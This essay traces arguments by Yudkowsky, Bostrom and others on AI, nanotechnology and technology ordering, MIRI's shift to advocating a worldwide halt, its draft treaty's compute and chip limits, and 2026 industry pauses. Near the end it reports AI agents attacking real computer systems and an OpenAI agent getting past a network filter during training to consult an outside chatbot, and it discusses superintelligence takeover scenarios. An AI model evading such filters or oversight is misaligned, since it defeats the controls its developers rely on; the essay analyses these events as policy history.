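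He used much the same language in *Creating Friendly AI*, warning against "blindly" panicking and running "screaming in the opposite direction" from one risk into a larger one. He called the need to feel in control "the will to meddle", and said people "flinch away" from unpleasant possibilities and so make no plans for failure. He thought relinquishment satisfied both impulses.

The last part of this diagnosis is useful because it can be checked. Someone who proposes a ban ought to be able to say what people should do if the ban fails, and Joy had not explained this.

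Yudkowsky ended his reply by telling Leitl that a delay was indeed too much to ask, unless Leitl could explain why slowing down would reduce the risk "in at least as much detail" as Yudkowsky had explained why it would increase it. He linked to the part of *Creating Friendly AI* that compared the technologies. He had a point, since a delay can do harm and a person who wants one should be willing to defend it. Leitl had mostly expressed alarm, without answering Yudkowsky's argument with one of his own.

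Yudkowsky's reply reverses the usual burden of proof. A company that wants to sell a new drug has to show that it is safe. Yudkowsky, who signed the reply as a research fellow of the organisation that intended to build the machine, instead asked someone it might kill to make the case for waiting. His demand for equal detail also favours whoever has written more, even though a longer argument has more steps that could be wrong.

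### Selective support

Yudkowsky proposed what he called selective support as an alternative to regulation and relinquishment. It meant choosing the technology one likes and trying to speed it up. He thought this was almost always the best way to influence the order in which technologies arrive. A campaign for a ban achieves nothing until it has enough political power to pass a law, whereas a group that supports a technology can make some progress immediately and more progress as more people agree with it.

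The Institute followed this policy by starting its own Friendly AI project, urging other AI projects to make their systems Friendly, and spreading *Creating Friendly AI* as widely as it could. Yudkowsky suggested that anyone else who wanted to affect the outcome should help, independently or by supporting the Institute.

This approach appeals to a small organisation because it can act without asking anyone's permission. Yudkowsky had been open about that advantage in *The Plan*. He wanted supporters to be ready to oppose attempts to regulate AI, or to "evade those regulations if they are successful", and thought that some laws might force the project to move to Australia or China. He also wrote that if the Singularity could arrive without ever becoming a public policy issue, perhaps it should, whereas Joy had wanted everyone to decide.

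Selective support works best when people can speed up the technology they like without speeding up the one they fear. Funding a vaccine, for example, does little to help someone spread the disease. Friendly and unfriendly AI have much more in common, because they need the same computers and many of the same methods. Yudkowsky estimated that at least nine-tenths of the work on a Friendly AI would go into making it intelligent, and anyone who learned of that work could use it to build an AI without making it Friendly.

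He accepted some of this spillover deliberately, writing that public approval of AI would speed it up relative to nanotechnology and counting that as an advantage. It may be one if nanotechnology is the greater danger, but if unfriendly AI is, making AI in general more popular could bring the disaster closer. The Institute's effort to spread a theory of Friendliness avoids this problem, because the theory doesn't help a careless developer make a machine more intelligent.

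### The Sysop

Yudkowsky hoped AI would be much more than an honest colleague in a nanotechnology laboratory. He called the first successful Friendly AI above the human level the "Transition Guide", because it would lead humanity into whatever came next. He thought it should probably become superintelligent and acquire as much material power as it could, as fast as possible. He argued that humans tend to abuse power because evolution rewarded their ancestors for doing so, and that an AI would have no such history.

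The AI could start by working out how proteins fold. It could then design useful proteins, buy them from commercial laboratories that already made DNA and proteins to order, and use them to build nanotechnology. AI has since become very good at predicting how proteins fold, but nobody has yet used it to build an assembler. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's argument, because he was imagining a far more intelligent machine, but he was clearly wrong to claim that cracking protein folding was "sufficient" for nanotechnology.

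The AI would then probably become the Sysop, his operating system for the whole solar system. It would sweep the Earth with microscopic machines and let each person choose between uploading their mind, which came with a six-billionth share of the solar system, and staying on Earth as they were. People could do as they liked with the matter they controlled until they tried to harm someone. If a person tried to turn some of it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, the matter would stop responding, as if a computer had returned an "illegal operation" error.

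Yudkowsky explained the need for a Sysop by criticising *Diaspora*, a novel by Greg Egan in which uploaded people live in many independent communities. He thought such a world would not stay peaceful. If attack was easier than defence, one aggressive community would eventually destroy the rest. If defence was easier, a ruler could torture trillions of people behind defences nobody could break. He thought a Sysop, a single system underneath all the communities, would prevent both.

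The Sysop is a much larger version of Drexler's active shield. Joy's fear that the shield might attack what it protected applies even more strongly to the Sysop, because a mistaken Sysop would control every weapon and nobody could switch it off. Yudkowsky answered that it would not be mistaken, because its makers would have given it good goals and the ability to correct their errors.

This links two of the numbers in the ordering argument, since an AI that can provide more protection also has to be more dangerous. A limited AI that advises governments and refuses to build weapons might do little harm if it went wrong, but it would not cut the nanotechnology risk from 50 percent to 5 percent. An AI that could do so would have to be powerful enough to control what everyone on Earth can build, and if it went wrong it could destroy them.

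Yudkowsky left the AI to decide whether to become a Sysop. It would not become one if someone showed that the two problems he saw with independent communities did not exist. It would also consider that some people would hate living under a Sysop. He regarded statements such as "no one entity can be trusted with power" as factual claims the AI could assess.

He had objected to regulation partly on ethical grounds, because the argument "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" stops working as soon as someone else makes it too. He would have said the Institute asked for no power, since the AI would belong to nobody and would give its programmers' opinions no special weight. But the programmers would decide to switch it on, and everyone else would have to live with the result, including people who did not believe a machine could be trusted to decide how much power it should have.

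### Bostrom's version

Bostrom gave a more cautious version of the ordering argument in *Existential Risks*. Like Yudkowsky, he thought an imperfect ban could be good enough for some technologies, such as ozone-destroying chemicals, but not for technologies where a single breach could end the world. He thought it was probably impossible to stop people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential.

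Bostrom therefore proposed differential technological development, which means "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the others. Yudkowsky's selective support does not include the slowing down. In biotechnology, Bostrom's proposal would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and protective equipment while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. A government could fund vaccines, for example, and refuse to fund research that might help someone make a weapon.

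On AI, however, Bostrom agreed with Yudkowsky that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology. He thought people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence "at some point no matter what", and that getting it early would reduce other risks, partly because it could advise on policy. Although it would also speed up nanotechnology, it could shorten the interval that worried Bostrom, between the first dangerous replicators and an adequate defence against them. If that interval fell from ten years to one, attackers would have much less time to act. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

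He allowed one main exception. If it mattered that the first superintelligence be an uploaded human mind rather than an artificial one, nanotechnology might have to come first, because it would make uploading much easier. Yudkowsky had considered the same route and rejected it because he did not think humanity could survive the wait.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom were not working independently, which weakens their agreement as evidence. In April 2001 Yudkowsky asked on the mailing list whether Bostrom's paper was out yet, and that June he quoted its definition of existential risk in *Creating Friendly AI*. Bostrom thanked Atkins for his comments and Joy for discussions, so he had heard the case for relinquishment from its best-known supporter.

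Bostrom's definition of existential risk makes permanent relinquishment look especially bad because it counts lost potential as well as extinction. One of the disasters on his list is a halt in technological progress that prevents people from ever becoming "posthuman". If everyone gave up genetics, nanotechnology and robotics for good and lived in peace for another million years, Joy would have called it a success, but Bostrom would probably have to count it as an existential disaster. Readers who don't think people have to become posthuman to fulfil their potential have no reason to accept Bostrom's verdict.

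A temporary halt, by contrast, leaves the potential intact. Bostrom noted that a delay of about 80 years might still count as an existential disaster if the aim was for people now alive to become posthuman, since nearly all of them would die first. He left open whether that should be the aim.

He was also much more willing than Yudkowsky to rely on governments. He imagined a case in which a leading laboratory had just built an assembler, and dangerous replicators would be much easier to make than a defence against them. Countries would then have to restrict the uses of assemblers until the defence was ready, and monitor one another closely. If a country refused and could not be persuaded, the others should force it to comply. He argued that merely deciding to develop such a technology without adequate regulation would be an act of aggression against everyone else.

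Bostrom applied this reasoning to nanotechnology, but it applies at least as well to AI. An organisation that tried to build a superintelligence without regulation would also expose the whole world to a risk of extinction, however good its intentions. By Bostrom's standard, other people would have grounds to stop it.

Bostrom used the principle of differential technological development to argue for building AI early, because he saw AI as a protection against nanotechnology, which he ranked as the greater danger. If AI is the greater danger, the same principle implies that people should slow down work that makes AI more powerful and speed up work that makes it safe.

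## The Institute's turn from building AI to halting it

Yudkowsky accepted in late 2002 that his early plans for AI would have been disastrous, but he did not call for a worldwide halt until 2023. For the two decades in between, he and the Singularity Institute hoped that someone careful, preferably themselves, would build a Friendly AI. The Institute, called MIRI since 2013, now campaigns for governments to stop everyone from building the kind of machine it set out to create.

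### The best project could still kill everyone

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky described looking back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realising what they would have done if anyone had made them work. He had never written the code, but took no comfort from this because he had fully intended to.

By 2001 he knew that an AI might not be Friendly, but he wrote that he still had not felt that failure was possible. He had grown up loving technology and had believed that if humanity survived nanotechnology, the Singularity would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost". He compared himself to a teenager who knows that cars crash but doesn't wear a seat belt.

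He also rejected his old argument for hurrying, which was that careless projects would otherwise finish first. He wrote that he was "not being graded on a curve", since even the most careful project might not be careful enough, and would then kill everyone just as a careless one would. He suspected that researchers who feared losing the race could easily imagine a rival's headline, but not six billion deaths they had caused. He concluded that he should have refused to proceed until he knew "positively that the ground is safe".

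Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments. He expected that making an AI Friendly would take longer than building the first powerful one, so a group that insisted on solving Friendliness first would probably finish too late. He preferred a machine that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would. If a careless rival's machine has a 99 percent chance of killing everyone and yours has an 80 percent chance, launching yours first raises humanity's chance of survival from 1 percent to 20 percent.

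That follows if the rival is certain to succeed eventually, and Yudkowsky had argued for years that nobody could stop such rivals. He told Legg to "turn your back on your rivals and the ticking clock" so that he could see the problem clearly. This is good advice for a researcher, but it does nothing about the rivals, and in 2008 Yudkowsky had no plan for stopping anyone else, though he had a reason to stop himself.

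### "'Someone' is us"

The Institute still meant to build the AI once it knew how. In a video posted in 2011, Yudkowsky said that his job was to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then "go and actually build one". He explained, "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." A commenter quotes the video beneath *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (Wei Dai, 2025).

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, made a similar case that May in a telephone and e-mail exchange with Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell. According to Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Tallinn thought research on Friendliness would raise the chance that someone built a Friendly AI before anything worse arrived. He compared the work to defusing a bomb. Dario Amodei, who was on the call and now runs Anthropic, doubted that anyone understood the situation well enough for that comparison. He said the actions people associate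 with defusing it might be "the ones most likely to set off the bomb".

Some evidence supports Amodei's worry. According to an article discussed in the comments on Wei Dai's post, Legg first heard of human-level AI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that this resulted from publicity, not from the plan to build Friendly AI, and he doubted that DeepMind's founders had ever seen the Institute as a competitor. But selective support had included publicity from the start, so this distinction does not clear the policy as a whole.

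In October 2013, Karnofsky, Amodei and the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt met Yudkowsky and MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, to discuss MIRI's strategy. According to MIRI's transcript (2014), Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not dealing with the problem, "so our mission: just go do it". He said the work did not have to happen "in MIRI's basement", but it would need a project far more concerned with safety than any that existed. He had never had much hope of handing safety results to "a random AGI project 30 years from now" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at about the human level). MIRI's published summary (2014) lists a dozen disagreements among the participants, none of them about whether governments should stop AI.

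Yudkowsky also said at the meeting that neural networks had "lost". Steinhardt corrected him, saying they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky had told the others that if Friendly AI turned out easier than he expected, it would be because an AI's internals were easier to make transparent. Companies have since built their leading systems from enormous neural networks, whose inner workings are hard to read, and this has made such transparency less likely.

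MIRI began a large engineering effort in 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led the organisation, wrote that the effort had "largely failed". One employee, commenting on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, still thought the final push had been the right bet but said it produced essentially nothing.

### "Shut it all down"

In March 2023, Yudkowsky declined to sign the open letter proposing a six-month pause because he thought it asked for too little. In *TIME*, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would shut down the big computing clusters, track every specialised chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden data centre, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

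He added that countries should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. Some readers took this as a proposal to launch nuclear weapons, so he explained two days later that he meant conventional strikes, even against a country that threatened nuclear retaliation. He wanted governments to announce this policy in advance because he thought unclear threats had helped to start both world wars.

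He cited as a precedent Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor. Without the attack, he thought, Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. The example is less reassuring than he suggests, because some historians think the attack pushed Iraq into a larger, secret weapons programme. Kurzweil had predicted that any ban would similarly drive work into secrecy. However, a secret AI project would need a great deal of electricity, and its electricity use would be harder to hide than a laboratory.

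### What changed

The *April 2024 Newsletter* gives two reasons for MIRI's new policy. MIRI had become more pessimistic about people solving the alignment problem (its current name for the problem of Friendliness) in time. It had also become more hopeful, "relatively speaking", that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development.

Estimates of the time left do not by themselves explain the turn. In 1999 Yudkowsky treated his deadline of 2010 as a reason to hurry. By 2013 he was talking about projects 30 years away. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate for human-level AI was nine years, about as short as his original deadline.

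His estimate of the safety work had changed much more. In 2001 he thought even a rushed project would spend no more than a tenth as long on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI. In *TIME* he wrote that making superhuman AI safe could easily take at least half as long as the 60 years it had taken to reach the AI of 2023. Someone who expects dangerous AI in nine years and a safe design in 30 has little to gain from trying to build AI first.

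This pessimism rests heavily on MIRI's own failures. One reader of its 2024 strategy update objected that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, many of them with the same assumptions, and that physics had sometimes advanced quickly after decades of confusion. That is a fair reason to keep working on alignment, but not to let companies build the machine in the meantime, since nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come.

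Yudkowsky's confidence in a ban rose much less. He wrote in 2023 that he did not expect governments to adopt his proposal, and added, "I expect that we all die." In its strategy update, MIRI called its policy work "very unlikely to save us" but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to succeed.

By the logic of his 2001 example, he could favor a ban without thinking it likely to work. With the figures he gave then, a ban needed about a 78 percent chance of working to be the safer choice. If instead even the best builder had a 95 percent chance of killing everyone, and a failed ban left a 99 percent risk, the ban would need only about a 4 percent chance. These figures are invented, but they show that losing faith in the builder is enough to reverse the conclusion, even for someone who still thinks governments will probably fail.

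In 2023 he still thought a plan that needed every country's consent would be hopeless, but he now argued that a coalition of nuclear powers could impose a halt on the rest. Russia's refusal to sign, for example, would not matter if the coalition could stop it from keeping its data centres.

MIRI had also underestimated the public. Yudkowsky reported that people outside the industry, on first hearing about the danger, often said that "maybe we should not build AGI, then", which he found saner than anything he had heard from the industry in 20 years. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, was surprised when Senator Chuck Schumer opened a 2023 forum by asking participants how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. Hibbard had accused the Institute in 2003 of despising ordinary people's judgement, and at the 2013 meeting Karnofsky and Amodei had thought it fairly easy to rally people behind safety.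 They were closer to the truth about public sympathy than Yudkowsky was, though that sympathy has not yet produced a ban.

Yudkowsky had originally wanted to build AI quickly because he feared nanotechnology, but that reason had disappeared. The *TIME* article mentions molecular manufacturing only as something a hostile AI might use. Without a more urgent danger, delaying AI is no longer as dangerous as he once thought.

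### The terms of the proposed halt

The Institute's new objective, according to *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024), was to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. By the end of that year, MIRI (2024) was describing an extinction-level catastrophe as "extremely likely" unless governments acted together.

Yudkowsky and Soares took the argument to general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies grow their AIs by training them and do not choose, or even know, the goals that result. A superintelligence with such goals would use the Earth's resources for its own purposes, and people would die as a side effect. They propose banning anyone from keeping more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also make it illegal to publish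 research into more efficient AI methods.

In November 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition with these main rules:

- **Training:** Nobody may train an AI with more than $10^{24}$ operations. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ are allowed under supervision.
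- **Chips:** Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must be in a registered site that inspectors monitor.
- **Research:** Countries forbid work that would bring superintelligence closer or make the other limits harder to check.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI used about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train GPT-4 in 2022, so the limit is about one-twentieth of that. The limit on chips makes the limit on training enforceable, because an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s, each performing about $10^{15}$ operations per second, would have to run continuously for roughly two years to reach $10^{24}$ operations.

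If governments will not agree to a halt now, MIRI wants them to at least build an "off switch", the laws and technical means they would need to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later.

Yudkowsky once attacked Joy's remedies as unworkable and now proposes a halt himself, but his halt differs from Joy's relinquishment. It covers one technology instead of three, includes penalties, which Joy's plan lacked, and is meant to be temporary. Bourgon wrote that it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence, so Bostrom's objection to permanent relinquishment does not apply.

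The draft treaty leaves open how the halt would end. Yudkowsky and Soares want people to use the time to make human beings more intelligent, for example by uploading minds to computers, so that smarter successors can solve alignment. In 1999 Yudkowsky had rejected uploading as far too slow. Byrnes thought that existing geniuses had done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI, and that a world with more geniuses might therefore reach the same disaster sooner. That risk would be much smaller if the halt stayed in force while the geniuses worked and they obeyed it.

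### Chips that inspectors can count

Joy feared technologies that would require only knowledge. Training a leading AI in 2026 also takes a vast number of specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the biggest operating site at about 946 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 800,000 American homes.

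An inspector can find a site like that from the air. A limit on the size of training runs applies whatever the owner's intentions, which avoids much of the trouble with the Biological Weapons Convention, under which inspectors would have to know what a scientist intended to do with a culture. Tracking chips would not be perfect, since smugglers have taken restricted Nvidia chips into China, but a secret project would need far more chips than fit in a few suitcases.

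Better algorithms weaken this control. MIRI's Technical Governance Team acknowledged in December 2025 that algorithmic progress steadily reduces the computing power needed to build an AI of a given ability. Epoch AI has estimated that the requirement falls roughly threefold each year. Yudkowsky allowed for this in *TIME*, saying that the ceiling should fall over time. At Epoch AI's rate, however, a ceiling of $10^{24}$ operations would have to fall to about $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ within eight years, and a single H100 can perform that many in less than two days. Inspectors would then have to look for individual chips in small rooms, which is the kind of difficulty Joy's plan faced.

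The draft treaty bans some research to slow this decline. If the ban cut the yearly improvement from a factor of three to 1.3, the same decline would take more than 30 years. But people can work on algorithms at a desk and copy them for free. The chip limits would be easiest to enforce at first, and later the halt would depend more and more on stopping people from pursuing and sharing knowledge, as Joy had wanted. Byrnes understood Yudkowsky to hope for at most a decade or two of extra time. Yudkowsky dismissed such a delay in 2001 but now thinks it is the best outcome people can get.

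### The pauses of 2026

No leading company stopped training after the 2023 letter. In October 2025 a broader group of scientists and public figures, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely. No government has adopted such a prohibition.

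Companies paused some of their work in 2026 after their AI agents began attacking real computer systems. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused part of its training for two weeks in August and held its largest planned run for longer, restarting that run on August 28. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended some riskier training for several weeks.

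In September an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company then announced a pause in all other training of its most capable models, and in any testing or use that let them operate tools. It promised to resume only when it was confident in its safeguards.

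These pauses show that a company can stop when it sees a specific fault, but they are much smaller than the halt MIRI wants. The companies chose when to stop and will choose when to restart, and they aim to fix their security so that they can carry on. Their competitors did not have to wait, and Google announced a new leading model on September 30, within days of OpenAI's latest pause.

Amodei's call for a slower pace that month had three parts: outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination across the industry, and cooperation between countries. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that commitment. These commitments did not require either company to slow down on its own.

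President Trump refused to help, saying in mid-September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). At the end of the month, the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reported his promise never to stifle AI. On September 29 he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The United States and China, the two governments MIRI's treaty would need most, have agreed to talk regularly about AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but they have not agreed to limit anything.

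In 2013 Yudkowsky said he would be "much more optimistic" if AI caused a series of gradually larger disasters that people could plot on a chart. He didn't expect this, because he thought a self-improving AI would become dangerous too suddenly. The attacks of 2026 look like the beginning of such a series, which is some evidence against his forecast. The companies have responded faster than he might have predicted, and the American government has responded much more weakly.

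### The case for building first

The American government's main argument is that China would not stop. Lawfare, a website on national security law, reports that Vice President J. D. Vance fears a pause could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. It also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's instruction to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The argument is a good reason not to stop alone, but it doesn't justify refusing an agreement that would also stop China. It also assumes that an American AI with the wrong goals would still serve Americans.

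The writer Scott Alexander's version relies less on national rivalry. As Grace summarises it, campaigners would mostly slow down the United States and the companies that listen to criticism, so reckless developers elsewhere would build advanced AI first. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander treats a victory by "the good guys" as a second-best outcome. But he doubts that it would matter much which leader won if the AI stayed under control, arguing that a ruler with unlimited power and wealth would have little reason to put anyone in camps. That seems too trusting, since rulers have harmed people who posed no threat to them.

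*Creating Friendly AI* made the argument about careless rivals in 2001, and MIRI now answers that a halt must bind those rivals too. Defenders of building first also argue, as Yudkowsky did not then, that researchers can't learn to make powerful AI safe without powerful AI to study. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023) calls alignment and capabilities "almost inseparable", because many methods that make a model behave better also make it more useful. It points out that alignment research went badly in the years before powerful models existed. MIRI's history supports this, since it spent much of that time on theory and was disappointed with the results.

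A halt would still leave researchers the existing models, which they are far from understanding. Critics of the draft treaty reply that it would slow practical safety work as well as dangerous development. One critic would let companies make their models more powerful whenever they could show convincingly that people would keep control of the models. He wanted an international body to decide, so he and MIRI agree that developers should not judge their own safety, but not on how much evidence would be enough.

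Wei Dai thought the Institute's original plan would have been bad even if alignment had been easy. Byrnes accepted most of his objections, including that a small group would gain enormous power and expose everyone to a danger they had not agreed to. But Byrnes argued that an international project would have the same faults, and that somebody would eventually build the AI. He guessed that the Institute in 2010 would have done it no worse than a large bureaucracy, and perhaps much better.

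Anthropic is now the best-known example of a company that says it is more careful than its rivals while competing with them to build the most capable AI. It once promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company weakened this promise in February and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company in a close race would rarely have such a lead, so the promise is weakest when careless developers are close behind, which is the situation that worried Yudkowsky in 2001.
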